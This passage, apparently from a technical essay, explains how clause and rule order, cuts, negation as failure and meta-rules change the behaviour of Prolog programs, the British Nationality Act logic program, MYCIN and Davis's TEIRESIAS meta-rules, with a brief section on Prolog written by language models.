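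In the top two rows, control changes only the order of the answers, which is the second of the four effects. In the bottom row, the engine misses a conclusion that follows, which is the third effect. The remaining version's fault is the most likely to go unnoticed in testing, because that version correctly answers every question whose answer is yes.

Blackburn and colleagues give another example, a program that defines 0 as a numeral and the successor of any numeral as a numeral. If the successor rule comes before the fact about 0, the program still confirms that 3 is a numeral. But when asked to list the numerals, it produces none, because it keeps applying the rule and never reaches the fact.

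Even the best order in the table can loop forever if the data contain a cycle. Suppose a clerk enters by mistake that Rose is a parent of Martha, which makes Martha her own ancestor. If someone then asks whether Martha is an ancestor of Peter, who is not in the records, the engine goes round the cycle and never answers. Before the mistake, the same rules gave the answer no. Many Prolog systems offer tabling, which breaks such cycles by recording the goals already under way.

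### The cut and the larger of two numbers

Programmers can also tell Prolog not to backtrack by using the cut, written `!`, a goal that always succeeds. Once the engine passes the cut, it drops the remaining clauses for the goal it was working on, along with any untried alternatives for the conditions to the left of the cut. This program uses a cut to find the larger of two numbers, with the result as the third argument.

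```
max(X, Y, X) :- X >= Y, !.
max(X, Y, Y).
```

For 5 and 2, the engine tries the first clause, confirms that 5 is at least 2, passes the cut and returns 5. For 2 and 5, the test fails before the engine reaches the cut, so it tries the second clause and returns 5.

Swapping the clauses makes the engine start with the one that has no test, so it gives 2 as the maximum of 5 and 2. It gives 5 if the user asks for another answer, but a program that calls *max* will normally use the first result. This is the fourth effect, in which clause order changes the answer.

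The untested clause, read as a claim, means that the larger of any two numbers is the second one. This is false, and a reviewer reading the clauses one at a time would be right to object. The program gives 5 only because the clause order and the cut keep the engine from reaching that clause when it would give a wrong answer. Logically, both answers follow from the two clauses as written. The programmer meant "otherwise, the larger is Y", but only the clause order and the cut express the "otherwise".

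The original order has a fault too. A user who asks for the larger of 5 and 2 gets 5, but a user who asks whether the larger is 2 gets yes. In the second query the result is already set to 2, so it doesn't match the conclusion of the upper clause, which requires the result to equal X, here 5. The engine therefore skips that clause's test and cut and goes to the lower clause, which matches.

Adding the missing condition, X < Y, to the lower clause fixes this. Both clauses are then true when read as claims, both questions get the right answer, and the order of the clauses no longer affects the result. The cut now only prevents a needless comparison on backtracking, so its only effect is the first one, speed. Prolog programmers call a cut green if removing it would not change the answers and red if it would.

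Programmers are still tempted to use red cuts because the omitted condition can be slow to check. If the upper clause depends on a long search rather than a comparison of two numbers, a lower clause with an explicit condition has to repeat that search to establish that the search fails.

The lender's applicant with an expired passport and a sufficient payslip shows how Prolog differs from OPS5. A Prolog programmer could write a clause that refuses an applicant with an expired passport and ends in a cut, followed by a clause that approves an applicant with sufficient income. The applicant is refused. Swapping the clauses and adding a cut to the approval would reverse the decision, just as switching from MEA to LEX did. But in Prolog the decision depends on the order of the clauses, which a reviewer can see in the file, and not on when the payslip arrived or whether the passport record was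 re-entered.

### Negation as failure

Programmers can use the cut to define a "not":

```
not(P) :- P, !, fail.
not(P).
```

The goal `fail` always fails. If the engine can prove P, it reaches the cut, which stops it from trying the second clause, and then fails. If it cannot prove P, it moves to the second clause and succeeds. This is negation as failure, which applies the closed-world assumption. Prolog provides it as the built-in operator `\+`. Swapping the two clauses would make `not(P)` succeed for every P.

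Pure clauses never imply that anything is false, so negation as failure needs a justification. Keith Clark supplied one in his 1978 paper *Negation as Failure*. He argued that a database of clauses implicitly stands for a stronger one, the completed database. If the only clause about barred people is that Bob is barred, the completed version is that a person is barred if and only if that person is Bob. The completed database also contains axioms about equality, which imply among other things that different names refer to different people. It then follows in ordinary logic that Ann is not barred. Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached by negation as failure follows from the completed database. The method is therefore justified when the programmer meant the clauses for a condition to cover every case.

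Apt and Bol's standard example of complete information is a railway timetable. It lists the trains that run, so a passenger can safely conclude that no others do. When information is incomplete, treating whatever can't be proved as false is a guess. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* uses the example of a house's wiring, in which one wire is live only if a certain switch is up. No clause records the switch as up, so the completed database implies that it is not up and that the wire is dead. An electrician should not rely on that conclusion if nobody has looked at the switch.

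Clark also had to define failure in a way that a program could detect, because no procedure can determine in general whether a statement lacks a proof. His rule therefore requires the search to fail after a finite number of steps. If the only clause is "*p* if *p*", the engine searches for a proof of *p* forever, so it cannot answer "not *p*" either. An endless search inside a "not" condition blocks every conclusion that depends on it. Apt and Bol point out that the completed database is not always consistent. For example, "*p* if not *p*" becomes "*p* if and only if not *p*", which is a contradiction.

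### Eligible applicants and the order of two conditions

Clark's justification comes with a restriction that most Prolog systems do not enforce. Suppose that a scheme accepts any applicant who is not barred:

```
applicant(ann).
barred(bob).
eligible(X) :- \+ barred(X), applicant(X).
```

Suppose a Prolog rule says that X is eligible if X is not barred and X is an applicant, and the program lists Ann as an applicant and Bob as barred. A query for who is eligible returns nobody. Prolog checks the conditions from left to right, so it tests "not barred" before X has a value. It does this by trying to prove that X is barred, which succeeds with X as Bob, so the condition fails and Prolog never looks at the list of applicants. If the programmer swaps the two conditions, Prolog first finds Ann among the applicants, then fails to prove that she is barred, and returns Ann.

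When X has no value, the "not barred" condition tests whether nobody at all is barred, rather than looking for someone who is not barred. If the user asks about Ann by name, X has a value from the start, and the answer is yes in either order. But if the user asks for everyone who is eligible, putting the "not barred" condition first leaves Ann off the list.

The mistake can stay hidden for a long time, because both versions list Ann while nobody is barred. Once a clerk bars anyone, even someone who has never applied, the version that starts with "not barred" returns an empty list.

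Apt and Bol describe the same fault in a program that defines a number as positive if it is not zero, and conclude that Prolog is not sound. Only pure programs keep the guarantee of soundness, and this program is not pure. The answer that nobody is eligible is wrong even by the completed database, which implies that Ann is eligible. Clark required the engine to select a negated goal only when that goal contains no variables.

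Prolog treats a failed search as a "no", and other rules can build on that answer. Suppose another clause closes the scheme if nobody is eligible. The program then closes the scheme if "not barred" comes first and keeps it open if "applicant" comes first. This is the fourth effect, whereas merely leaving Ann off a list would be the third. It comes from the order of two conditions, even though "not barred and an applicant" and "an applicant and not barred" mean the same thing in English.

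Programmers usually avoid the problem by writing negated conditions last. SICStus and other modern systems also let a programmer declare that certain goals must wait until their variables have values, and the engine then takes the leftmost goal that is not waiting. If the programmer puts the "not barred" test in its own clause with such a declaration, the search returns Ann whichever condition comes first. If a variable never gets a value, SICStus prints the waiting goals next to the answer, because the answer holds only if those goals do.

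### The British Nationality Act as a program

Law is a demanding test of these ideas because it is already written as rules and people's rights depend on the conclusions. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and three colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into clauses. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. The complete version had about 500 rules. The team ran about 150 of them, covering how people acquire citizenship, on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They tested the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people, so the project shows that the approach is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it errs.

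Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that Prolog, because of restrictions made for efficiency, sometimes falls into an infinite loop and fails to prove something their clauses imply, whereas a complete theorem prover could in theory derive every consequence. They mention this as a general limit of Prolog, not as a fault they came across in the Act.

Their remarks on order concern the dialogue with the user. The program asks for facts as it needs them, and they write that the quality of the dialogue is sensitive to the order of the rules for acquiring citizenship and of the conditions within each rule. They spent relatively little effort on adjusting either. In their sample run, a user asks whether Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen in January 1984. The program asks who Peter's father is, and then asks seven questions about the father, William: when he was born, whether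 he had died before Peter's birth, whether he was born in the UK, whether he was a foundling, whether he was adopted, and two about his status before the Act came into force. If the program had asked about Peter's mother first, and she had qualified, none of the seven would have been necessary. Peter is a citizen either way, so this is the second effect, but a user would notice it more than the others.

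Exceptions need negation. Section 11(1) of the Act gives citizenship to a group of people "subject to subsection (2)", which excludes some of them. Sergot and colleagues wrote a separate rule for who is excluded and added to the general rule the condition that the person is not excluded. The general rule could have stayed as it was in OPS5, but it has to change in Prolog, and anyone who reads the changed rule can see that an exception exists. *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski, 1989) describes a mechanical way to add such conditions. If the law forbids a conclusion under some condition, the method adds "and not" that condition to every rule with that conclusion, so the program can never derive both the conclusion and its prohibition.

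Section 1(2), on abandoned babies, was harder. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country, "unless the contrary is shown". The natural translation uses two negations, making the baby a citizen if it is not the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If both are negation as failure and nobody knows who the parents are, the engine cannot prove that a parent qualifies, so it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent. The outer "not" then fails, and the program does not grant citizenship, although the baby is a citizen under the Act.

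Reordering the conditions would not help, because the fault is in the meaning of "not". Sergot and colleagues kept the outer negation as failure and replaced the inner one with a condition that holds only if both parents are identified and shown not to qualify. When the parents are unknown, the engine cannot establish this condition, so it concludes that the baby is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues could not write out every way a parent might fail to qualify, so the program asks the user about the parents' status, but only after it has established the other facts.

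The conclusion that the baby is a citizen is also nonmonotonic, because the program withdraws it if someone later identifies the parents and neither was a citizen or settled in the UK. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for this case and thought its drafters had not anticipated it.

Kowalski later identified the underlying problem, which is that programmers write the "if" half of a definition and negation as failure supplies the "only if" half, whether or not they intended it. He proposed that programmers declare when they have given all the clauses for a condition, and that the engine use negation as failure only for those conditions. Section 37(4) of the Act similarly closes the list of ways to become a Commonwealth citizen or British subject, by providing that nobody shall have either status except under the Act.

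Sergot and colleagues claimed that each statement in a Prolog program can be understood independently of the others, because it refers to people and dates rather than the state of the computer's memory. The claim is right for pure clauses but weaker for clauses containing "not", because whether a negated condition succeeds depends on every clause that might prove the opposite, and on whether its variables have values when the engine reaches it.

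### Prolog written by language models

In *π-CoT*, a method for answering questions that need several pieces of information, a language model turns a question into a Prolog query and extracts facts from text to answer its parts. *π-CoT* (2025) reports that Prolog returned no solution for 27.0% of the questions in one set, 20.0% in another and 39.6% in a third. Manual inspection traced the failures to queries and facts that Prolog could not parse, often because of quotation marks, and to missing information or names that did not match exactly. The paper does not list clause order or endless search among the causes.

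Mesnard and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solve the first 33 of the 88 exercises in the well-known collection Ninety-Nine Prolog Problems. The model wrote the programs and 508 tests, then proved properties of the programs, including that they terminate. A separate program, LPTP, checked the proofs. Mesnard and colleagues excluded the cut, and they note that published solutions to the same exercises very often use such impure features. The finished programs had 58 procedures in 150 lines of code, and the proofs had 257 lemmas and ran to about 11,800 lines. The researchers also inspected every file by hand and often had to suggest which properties to prove. Since they report finished, corrected work, their numbers do not show how often the model's first attempt would loop.

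The termination results have conditions attached. The program for the first exercise finds the last element of a list:

```
my_last(X, [X]).
my_last(X, [_|L]) :- my_last(X, L).
```

The lemma is that the program terminates if its second argument is a list. It does not cover a user who supplies the last element and asks for the lists that end with it. There are infinitely many such lists, and Prolog keeps producing them as long as the user asks for more. With the clauses in the opposite order, it would produce none.

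## The order of conditions and rules in MYCIN

MYCIN chains backward like Prolog, but it tries every rule that bears on a question instead of stopping at the first one that succeeds. It does this because its rules supply degrees of evidence rather than proofs, and one rule may suggest that an organism is bacteroides while another suggests that it is E. coli. Order therefore matters much less in MYCIN than in Prolog, though it still has some effect.

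### How MYCIN answers a question

As usual in backward chaining, a condition that MYCIN cannot yet evaluate becomes a new goal. Davis and colleagues designed MYCIN to make this goal more general. If a rule requires the organism to be E. coli, for example, MYCIN goes through every rule about identity to determine what the organism is. Its questions therefore tend to be grouped by topic.

If the rules don't establish a fact, MYCIN asks the physician. For facts that usually come straight from a laboratory, it asks first and uses the rules only if the physician doesn't know.

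Each condition has a value of up to 1, and MYCIN takes the lowest as the value of all the conditions together. If this exceeds 0.2, MYCIN draws the conclusion and multiplies the value by the rule's certainty factor, which is the strength of the rule. In Davis and colleagues' sample consultation, the physician is sure of a primary bacteremia and of a blood culture, but gives only 0.6 for the gut as the organism's point of entry. The bacteroides rule has a certainty factor of 0.7, so it contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The order of the conditions does not affect this number, because the lowest of the three values is the same in any order.

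Davis and colleagues thought it appropriate in clinical medicine to consider all the possibilities and weigh all the evidence. The search was also small enough to be practical. *Strategies* (1980), a draft chapter on controlling the use of rules, reports that no goal had more than about 30 relevant rules in 1975, and that the maximum had risen to about 50 by June 1978. *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, reports that a consultation took 20 to 70 questions and that the program ran about 50 rules a second. The developers also acknowledge in that chapter that MYCIN's design assumes there is time to gather everything relevant, which a physician in an emergency does not have.

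### Adding up the evidence

Even if a system tries every rule, the order of the rules can affect its conclusions unless the evidence combines to the same total in any order. MYCIN's original method keeps separate totals for the evidence for and against a hypothesis. Each new item raises its total by a fraction of the remaining distance to 1, so a total of *x* and a new item *y* give *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). The overall certainty is the total for the hypothesis minus the total against it.

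MYCIN's developers later revised the method because one contrary item could cancel much of the support for a conclusion. With 0.99 in favour and 0.8 against, the original result is 0.19, which MYCIN treats as unknown because it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The revised function divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two amounts, which here gives 0.19 / 0.2 = 0.95. It also lets the program keep one running total instead of separate totals for and against.

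Suppose three rules contribute 0.4, 0.5 and −0.3 to the same hypothesis.

| Order of the evidence | Original function | Revised function, running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4, 0.5, −0.3 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.57 |
| 0.4, −0.3, 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4, then 0.14, then 0.57 |
| −0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | −0.3, then 0.29, then 0.57 |

The two functions give different totals, but neither depends on order. In the original function, *x* + *y*(1 − *x*) equals 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), so swapping *x* and *y* doesn't change the result. For the revised function, we can convert each positive item *x* to 1/(1 − *x*) and each negative item −*x* to 1 − *x*. Combining two items then multiplies their converted values, and multiplication gives the same product in any order. Here the converted values are 1.67, 2 and 0.7, their product is 2.33, and converting back gives 1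 − 1/2.33 = 0.57.

A programmer could easily lose this property by keeping a single running total but still using plain subtraction. The second row of the table would give 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, while the first row would still give 0.4.

The order in which MYCIN tries rules doesn't matter if the same rules contribute the same amounts. It can matter if it affects which rules contribute or which questions the physician has to answer.

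### Rule 535 and the purpose of its conditions

The closest study of order in MYCIN came from an attempt to teach with it. William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, and found that much of what the students needed was not in the rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the book version of a 1983 article, showed that conditions which look alike have different purposes. (A clause in MYCIN is one condition, not a whole rule as in Prolog.)

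His example is Rule 535, which concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. If all five conditions hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

| Condition of Rule 535 | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| The infection that requires therapy is meningitis | context |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | context |
| The meningitis is bacterial | context |
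| The patient is over 17 | screening |
| The patient is an alcoholic | medical evidence |

The context clauses determine when MYCIN considers the rule and the order in which it pursues its goals, with meningitis in general before bacterial meningitis. The age condition is a screening clause, which prevents an unnecessary question. MYCIN's rule authors assumed that a patient who is not an adult is not an alcoholic, so if the age condition fails, MYCIN leaves the rule without asking about drinking.

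Swapping the rule's last two conditions would change the questions MYCIN asks but not its conclusions. If the patient is nine and MYCIN has not yet recorded the age, the program would ask whether the child is an alcoholic before finding that the child is under 18. The rule fails in either order. The extra answer doesn't alter other conclusions, because any other rule that uses it would have led MYCIN to ask the question anyway. For an adult alcoholic, the rule succeeds in either order with the same certainty.

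In practice, even the question might not appear, because MYCIN previews each rule before working through it. The preview checks whether the facts already on record make any condition false. If they do, MYCIN skips the rule without looking into the other conditions. In the sample consultation, the patient's age is the third question, long before any question about circumstantial evidence. With the age on record, the preview would reject Rule 535 for a child whichever condition came first.

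The order of conditions matters more when the screening fact first comes up in the rule itself. One of Clancey's examples requires that the patient has had surgery and that the patient has had neurosurgery. The first condition is logically redundant, because anyone who has had neurosurgery has had surgery, but it lets MYCIN skip the question about neurosurgery if the patient has had no surgery. Another rule checks that a complete blood count is available before it tests the white cell count, which is part of the blood count. If the white cell count came first, a physician without a blood count would have to answer "unknown" to a question that made no sense.

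Someone who reads Rule 535 as a medical claim could easily misunderstand its age condition. Clancey describes an explanation program that justifies the rule on the grounds that alcoholics can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have low resistance. This argument does not depend on the patient being over 17. The rule still contributes nothing for a 16-year-old alcoholic, so including the screening clause changes the conclusion, although its position does not.

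Clancey's program strips out the context and screening clauses before it explains a rule. He reports that this leaves a single condition in the vast majority of rules. Where more remain, the extra conditions also carry medical content. For example, a certain rash suggests the bacterium *Neisseria* only if the patient does not have leukaemia, because leukaemia could also cause the rash. The leukaemia condition has the same form as a screening clause, but it is part of the evidence, and telling the two apart requires some medical knowledge.

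### Rule 092, a procedure written as a rule

MYCIN's top-level rule, Rule 092, has three conditions:

1. Gather information about the cultures taken from the patient and the therapy under way.
2. Determine whether the organisms growing on the cultures require therapy.
3. Consider circumstantial evidence for additional organisms that therapy should cover.

The conclusion of Rule 092 is to determine the best therapy. Neither this conclusion nor the rule's conditions can be true or false, so the rule is not really an assertion. Clancey calls it a task rule and regards it as more of a procedure than a logical "and". MYCIN does the work in the order the conditions are listed.

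MYCIN's whole diagnostic plan follows from this rule and the context clauses below it. Clancey reconstructed the plan by listing the goals in the order MYCIN settles them. The second condition leads MYCIN to determine whether there is an infection, which kind it is, whether any cultures are contaminated, whether any show significant growth, and which organism is present. The third condition leads it back to infection and meningitis, which it has already settled, and then to whether the meningitis is bacterial and which specific bacteria to cover. Both passes go from general to specific, much as a teacher would recommend, but no rule expresses that strategy.

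Clancey does not work out what would happen if someone reordered the conditions of Rule 092. Backward chaining would prevent many of the resulting errors, because MYCIN looks for any missing fact that a rule needs. If the second and third conditions were swapped, MYCIN would reach Rule 535 before it had dealt with the organisms on the cultures. Rule 535 requires that only circumstantial evidence be available, which presumably depends on those cultures. If MYCIN treats this condition as a goal like any other, it would examine the cultures at that point, and only the dialogue would change. But if the condition merely tests for a result that the earlier step should have produced, Rule 535 could fire when it shouldn't. The English versions of the two rules don't show which is the case.

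Davis and colleagues admit that it can be difficult to write rules that will produce a desired sequence of actions when the program runs them backward. They say they got better at "thinking backward" with practice.

### Rule 086, which tests its own conclusion

For most rules, then, a different order of work changes at most the questions MYCIN asks. Rule 086, which concerns aerobicity (whether an organism can grow in the presence of oxygen), is an exception. If the aerobicity is not known and the culture is more than two days old, there is evidence of 0.5 that the organism is an obligate aerobe and 0.5 that it is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Clancey explains that if nothing has grown in the culture, the organism may be slow-growing.

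Clancey calls the rule self-referencing because it both tests aerobicity and draws a conclusion about it. MYCIN tries such rules only after all the ordinary rules for the same goal. It saves the total from the ordinary rules and uses it to test the conditions of the self-referencing ones. Since each self-referencing rule tests this same total rather than the results of the others, the order in which MYCIN tries the self-referencing rules shouldn't matter.

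Suppose the culture is three days old and one ordinary rule gives evidence of 0.6 that the organism is anaerobic, meaning it cannot grow in oxygen.

| | Rule 086 runs last | Rule 086 runs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the aerobicity unknown when MYCIN tests it? | no | yes |
| Anaerobic | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Obligate aerobe | no evidence | 0.5 |
| Facultative | no evidence | 0.5 |

If Rule 086 runs first, MYCIN assigns moderate certainty to three incompatible answers. The error can spread because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.2, which lets rules that require a facultative organism fire. These rules may add evidence for bacteria that the therapy then has to cover, so the patient could receive an unnecessary drug. This is the fourth effect of control.

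Certainty factors do not prevent this. The same pieces of evidence always give the same total, but running Rule 086 early adds two pieces that should not be there. The cause is the condition "not known", which tests for an absence, as do the loan example and Prolog's negation as failure.

If MYCIN did not run self-referencing rules last, Rule 086 would need a long list of conditions to exclude every situation that the other aerobicity rules cover. Other self-referencing rules supply a default or settle a conflict. One assumes that a coccus (a round bacterium) is gram-positive if its gram stain, a standard laboratory test, is unknown. Another rules out tuberculosis if there is evidence for both tuberculosis and a fungal infection and the evidence for the fungus is hard data. Readers can see that these rules mention their own conclusions, but they have to know how the interpreter works to know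 that the rules run last.

### Unity paths and stopping at certainty

MYCIN's search is not always exhaustive. It stops working on a goal as soon as one rule gives the answer with certainty. Before it tries the full list of rules, it also looks for what Davis and colleagues call a unity path, a chain of rules that all have a certainty factor of 1 and that lead from known facts to the answer. It does this even before asking for a laboratory result, to avoid asking about something that follows from what the physician has already entered. This search is short because few rules have a factor of 1.

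Two rules from Clancey's sample consultation can form such a path. Rule 343 concludes that a patient who is not a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection) is definitely not immunosuppressed. Rule 395 concludes that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. Once the physician says that J. Smith is not a compromised host, MYCIN can conclude, without asking, that Smith has not received corticosteroids. It then rejects Rule 543, which has the same context clauses as Rule 535 but treats corticosteroids as evidence for E. coli (0.4) and other bacteria.

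Stopping once a hypothesis is certain normally doesn't change the conclusion. Under the revised function, a certainty of 1 stays at 1 unless some of the contrary evidence is −1. The original method has the same effect because it discards contrary evidence once a hypothesis is certain. But if one rule makes a hypothesis definitely true and another makes it definitely false, MYCIN accepts the conclusion of whichever rule it tries first. This can happen only if the rules contradict each other. Davis and colleagues wanted a rule set without contradictions, but wrote that those arising through chains of rules are hard to detect and that they had only begun to work on the problem.

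A physician's answers can also contradict the rules. Suppose a physician forgets that steroids weaken a patient's defences and answers that Smith, who is taking them, is not a compromised host. MYCIN then never asks about steroids, and Rule 543 adds nothing. If the developers had marked steroids as a fact to ask for first, the physician might have answered correctly, in which case E. coli would have gained 0.4. Changing the questions but not the rules leaves the conclusion unchanged only if the physician's answers are consistent with the rules.

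The unity path and the preview do not appear in the knowledge base. *Additional Knowledge Structures* describes them as buried in the code of the rule interpreter, where neither the user nor other parts of the system can examine them.

### Who decided the order of the rules?

The order of the rules within a goal also affects the dialogue. MYCIN takes all the rules that bear on a goal and tries them by number. Clancey points out that if it tries Rule 535 before Rule 543, it considers alcoholism before steroids. According to him, rule authors could not choose this order, because it depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the study, Clancey (1981) calls the order "fixed, but completely arbitrary".

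An excerpt from a consultation shows the result. MYCIN asks in turn about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. Clancey groups the questions by the organism they bear on, which puts alcoholism and removal of the spleen together, but MYCIN asks three other questions between them. Davis and colleagues had wanted the flow of questions to show "purposefulness" and not to depend on programming considerations.

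Some of the ordering in MYCIN was deliberate, however. Davis and colleagues report that the system asked about positive cultures, those that showed bacterial growth, before negative ones. They say this at first depended on the order of a list in the code, which someone had arranged by hand for the physicians' convenience. The developers later moved the preference into a meta-rule, a rule about the use of other rules. Clancey may still be right about the meningitis rules he studied. But where someone ordered a list deliberately, the order reflected a decision about how to run a consultation, and nobody could have found that decision by reading the rules.

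MYCIN's developers were under little pressure to improve the order. Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, recalls that work on MYCIN at the time concentrated on the medical knowledge needed to get the diagnosis right, not on the knowledge needed to find it efficiently. Since MYCIN tried all the rules, a bad order only made the dialogue disjointed.

The effects of changing the knowledge base could be hard for developers to predict. Davis and colleagues present it as an advantage that they could add a new rule "to the pot" without changing any of the others. But MYCIN then considers the new rule for every goal it bears on, and each of the rule's conditions can open new goals and prompt new questions. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, argued that experts must be able to predict the effect of adding knowledge. In this respect he preferred the forward chaining of DENDRAL, a program that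 worked out the structure of molecules, to MYCIN's backward chaining.

### What WHY and HOW could not explain

Physicians could interrupt MYCIN to ask WHY it needed a piece of information or HOW it had reached a conclusion. MYCIN interpreted WHY as asking which rule the current goal appeared in and what that rule concluded. When it asked whether J. Smith was a compromised host, the physician could type WHY three times and see Rule 343, then Rule 395, then Rule 543, following the reasoning from the question up to the organisms that might be causing the infection. HOW traced a conclusion down to the rules that had produced it.

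These explanations cover part of how MYCIN controls its use of rules. If a physician asks after the consultation whether MYCIN considered steroids, it replies that Rule 543 could have used that fact, but that the condition about steroids was already known to be false. The physician can learn from this that MYCIN skipped a rule and which condition was responsible.

MYCIN cannot explain the order of its reasoning. It pursues meningitis before it determines whether the infection is bacterial because a rule's author wrote the conditions in that order, but the system does not record the author's reason. It considers alcoholism before steroids only because one rule has a lower number. The WHY command does not reveal this. It explains each question by citing the rule that needs the answer, without comparing that rule with the others MYCIN could have tried first.

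MYCIN's explanations also present all of a rule's conditions alike. In reply to the third WHY, MYCIN lists the context clauses of Rule 543 as already established and the steroids clause as not yet established. A student who asked WHY about alcoholism would see the patient's age listed alongside the type of infection, with no sign that the age clause is there to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

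Physicians could add a number to WHY to get an explanation that covered several steps at once. MYCIN measured each step by the rule's certainty factor and treated a rule with a factor of 1 as having no information, so the definitional rules that make up unity paths added nothing to the distance. This spared physicians obvious explanations, but it also made it easier to overlook how MYCIN ruled out steroids without asking.

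Davis, who developed the explanation program, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to justify its rules or its plans. Buchanan added that it explained itself in the same way to every user. When Clancey rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, with its strategy written out separately, he could not get the missing reasons from the program and needed many hours with the people who had written the rules to work out what the conditions were for.

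## Meta-rules: rules about which rules to use

MYCIN's order of work depended on rule numbers, hand-arranged lists and the interpreter's code, none of which a reader could see in the rules. Davis proposed writing the order down as further rules, called meta-rules. He developed them as part of TEIRESIAS, a program that helped people build and maintain rule bases, and ran them in MYCIN.

### Too many applicable rules

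A backward-chaining program like MYCIN fetches every rule that concludes something about its current goal. Davis used the term "saturation" for the state in which so many rules qualify, such as a hundred or more, that the program cannot realistically try them all without guidance.

One remedy is to narrow the rules' conditions so that fewer rules qualify at any moment. Davis doubted that this would work for long. Anyone adding a rule would have to compare it in detail with all the others, and conditions tailored to the current rule base would need revising whenever it changed. He preferred to let the program fetch too many rules and then guide its choice among them.

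He therefore divided the use of rules into three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** The program fetches the rules that might help, for example all those that conclude something about the current goal.
2. **Refinement.** It shortens or reorders that list.
3. **Execution.** It applies one or more of the rules that remain.

OPS5's LEX and MEA strategies operate at the refinement step, but they apply the same general criteria to every subject. Meta-rules let the programmer add knowledge about a particular subject, such as medicine or investment, to that step.

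A faster computer does not always remove the need for advice about which rules to use. Suppose a program contains the facts that John is human and that the mother of any human is human. It can apply the rule about mothers forever, deriving a new, true conclusion each time, without ever reaching the one it needs. A fixed limit on the number of applications would stop this, but the program could not establish that an ancestor beyond that limit was human. Davis concluded that the program needs a reason to use the rule or not to use it.

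### Two meta-rules for a stock adviser

To spare his readers the medicine, Davis replaced MYCIN's medical terms with financial ones and presented the result as a program that recommends shares. Two of its ordinary rules are:

- Rule 27: if the investment is long-term, its risk should be low, and the economy is heading for a recession, then Pacific Gas and Electric is a likely choice (0.7).
- Rule 76: if the risk should be high, the investment is short-term, and the area is gambling, then Bally is a likely choice (0.6).

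Two meta-rules advise on the use of rules like these:

- Meta-rule 1: if the index of leading economic indicators has climbed steadily for several months, then rules with a condition about a coming recession are probably not useful (0.7).
- Meta-rule 2: if the client is over 60, then rules that mention low risk should very probably (0.8) come before rules that mention high risk.

The numbers are certainty factors, as in MYCIN. A meta-rule has the same format as an ordinary rule and runs on the same inference engine, but its conclusion is about either the usefulness of some rules or the order of two groups of rules.

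When the program has to choose a share, it goes through these steps:

1. Fetch the list of rules that conclude something about the choice of share.
2. Fetch the meta-rules that the programmer has attached to that goal.
3. Run the meta-rules and collect their conclusions about utility and order.
4. Work out the orderings that follow from the ones collected. If A must come before B and B before C, then A must come before C. This is the transitive closure of the orderings.
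5. Delete every rule whose utility is −1, which means that it is definitely not useful.
6. Sort the rest. One rule goes before another if an ordering requires it, or if its utility is higher.
7. Run the rules that remain, in their new order.

Step 4 comes before the deletions, so A still precedes C even if the program then deletes B.

Meta-rules can have meta-rules of their own. Before the program runs the meta-rules for a goal, it checks for a higher-level set about how to use them, then for a set above that, and so on until it finds none. Davis found no example of a second-level meta-rule in MYCIN's domain, though he says he made little effort to look.

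In Davis's own example, the two tests used to sort the rules can conflict. Suppose the client is 65 and the index is rising. Meta-rule 1 gives Rule 27 a utility of −0.7, while Rule 76 keeps a neutral 0, so Rule 76 goes first by utility. Meta-rule 2 puts low risk before high risk, so Rule 27 goes first by order. The published criteria join the two tests with "or" without specifying which prevails. Davis lists the ordering test first, so the natural reading is that it prevails.

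Meta-rules can also conflict over ordering. If one concludes that group X should precede group Y and another concludes the reverse, the certainty factors decide between them. But one meta-rule may put A before B, another B before C, and a third C before A, each sensible to its author. The transitive closure then puts each of these rules before the others, so no order satisfies it and the result depends on how the sorting program works. Davis notes that the system did not check for inconsistent orderings and should someday do so.

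### Utility and validity

According to Meta-rule 1, Rule 27 will probably fail when the index is rising, perhaps after a lot of work to establish whether a recession is coming. This does not imply that Rule 27 is wrong. Davis uses "validity" for whether a rule is correct and "utility" for whether it is likely to be useful, and he insists that a programmer must not mix the two.

Suppose someone deleted the meta-rule and added a fourth condition to Rule 27, "the index has not been rising". Rule 27 would then fail whenever the index rose, even when a recession was coming. Davis gives a similar medical example of a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. Acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder, could be the cause, but it is rare in children and laborious to diagnose, so a physician checks for appendicitis and other causes first. If a programmer wrote this advice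 as an age condition in the porphyria rule, the program could never diagnose the disease in a child.

The age condition in MYCIN's Rule 535 is there only to avoid asking a question, but it also stops the rule from taking a 16-year-old's alcoholism into account.

A small rule list shows how far the distinction protects the answer. The goal is to decide what level of risk suits a client, and the program tries these rules in order:

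1. If the client has at least two years' experience of investing, then high risk (0.4).
2. If the client is investing as a trustee for someone else, then low risk (1).
3. If the client is under 40, then high risk (0.5).
4. If the client wants a regular income, then low risk (0.3).

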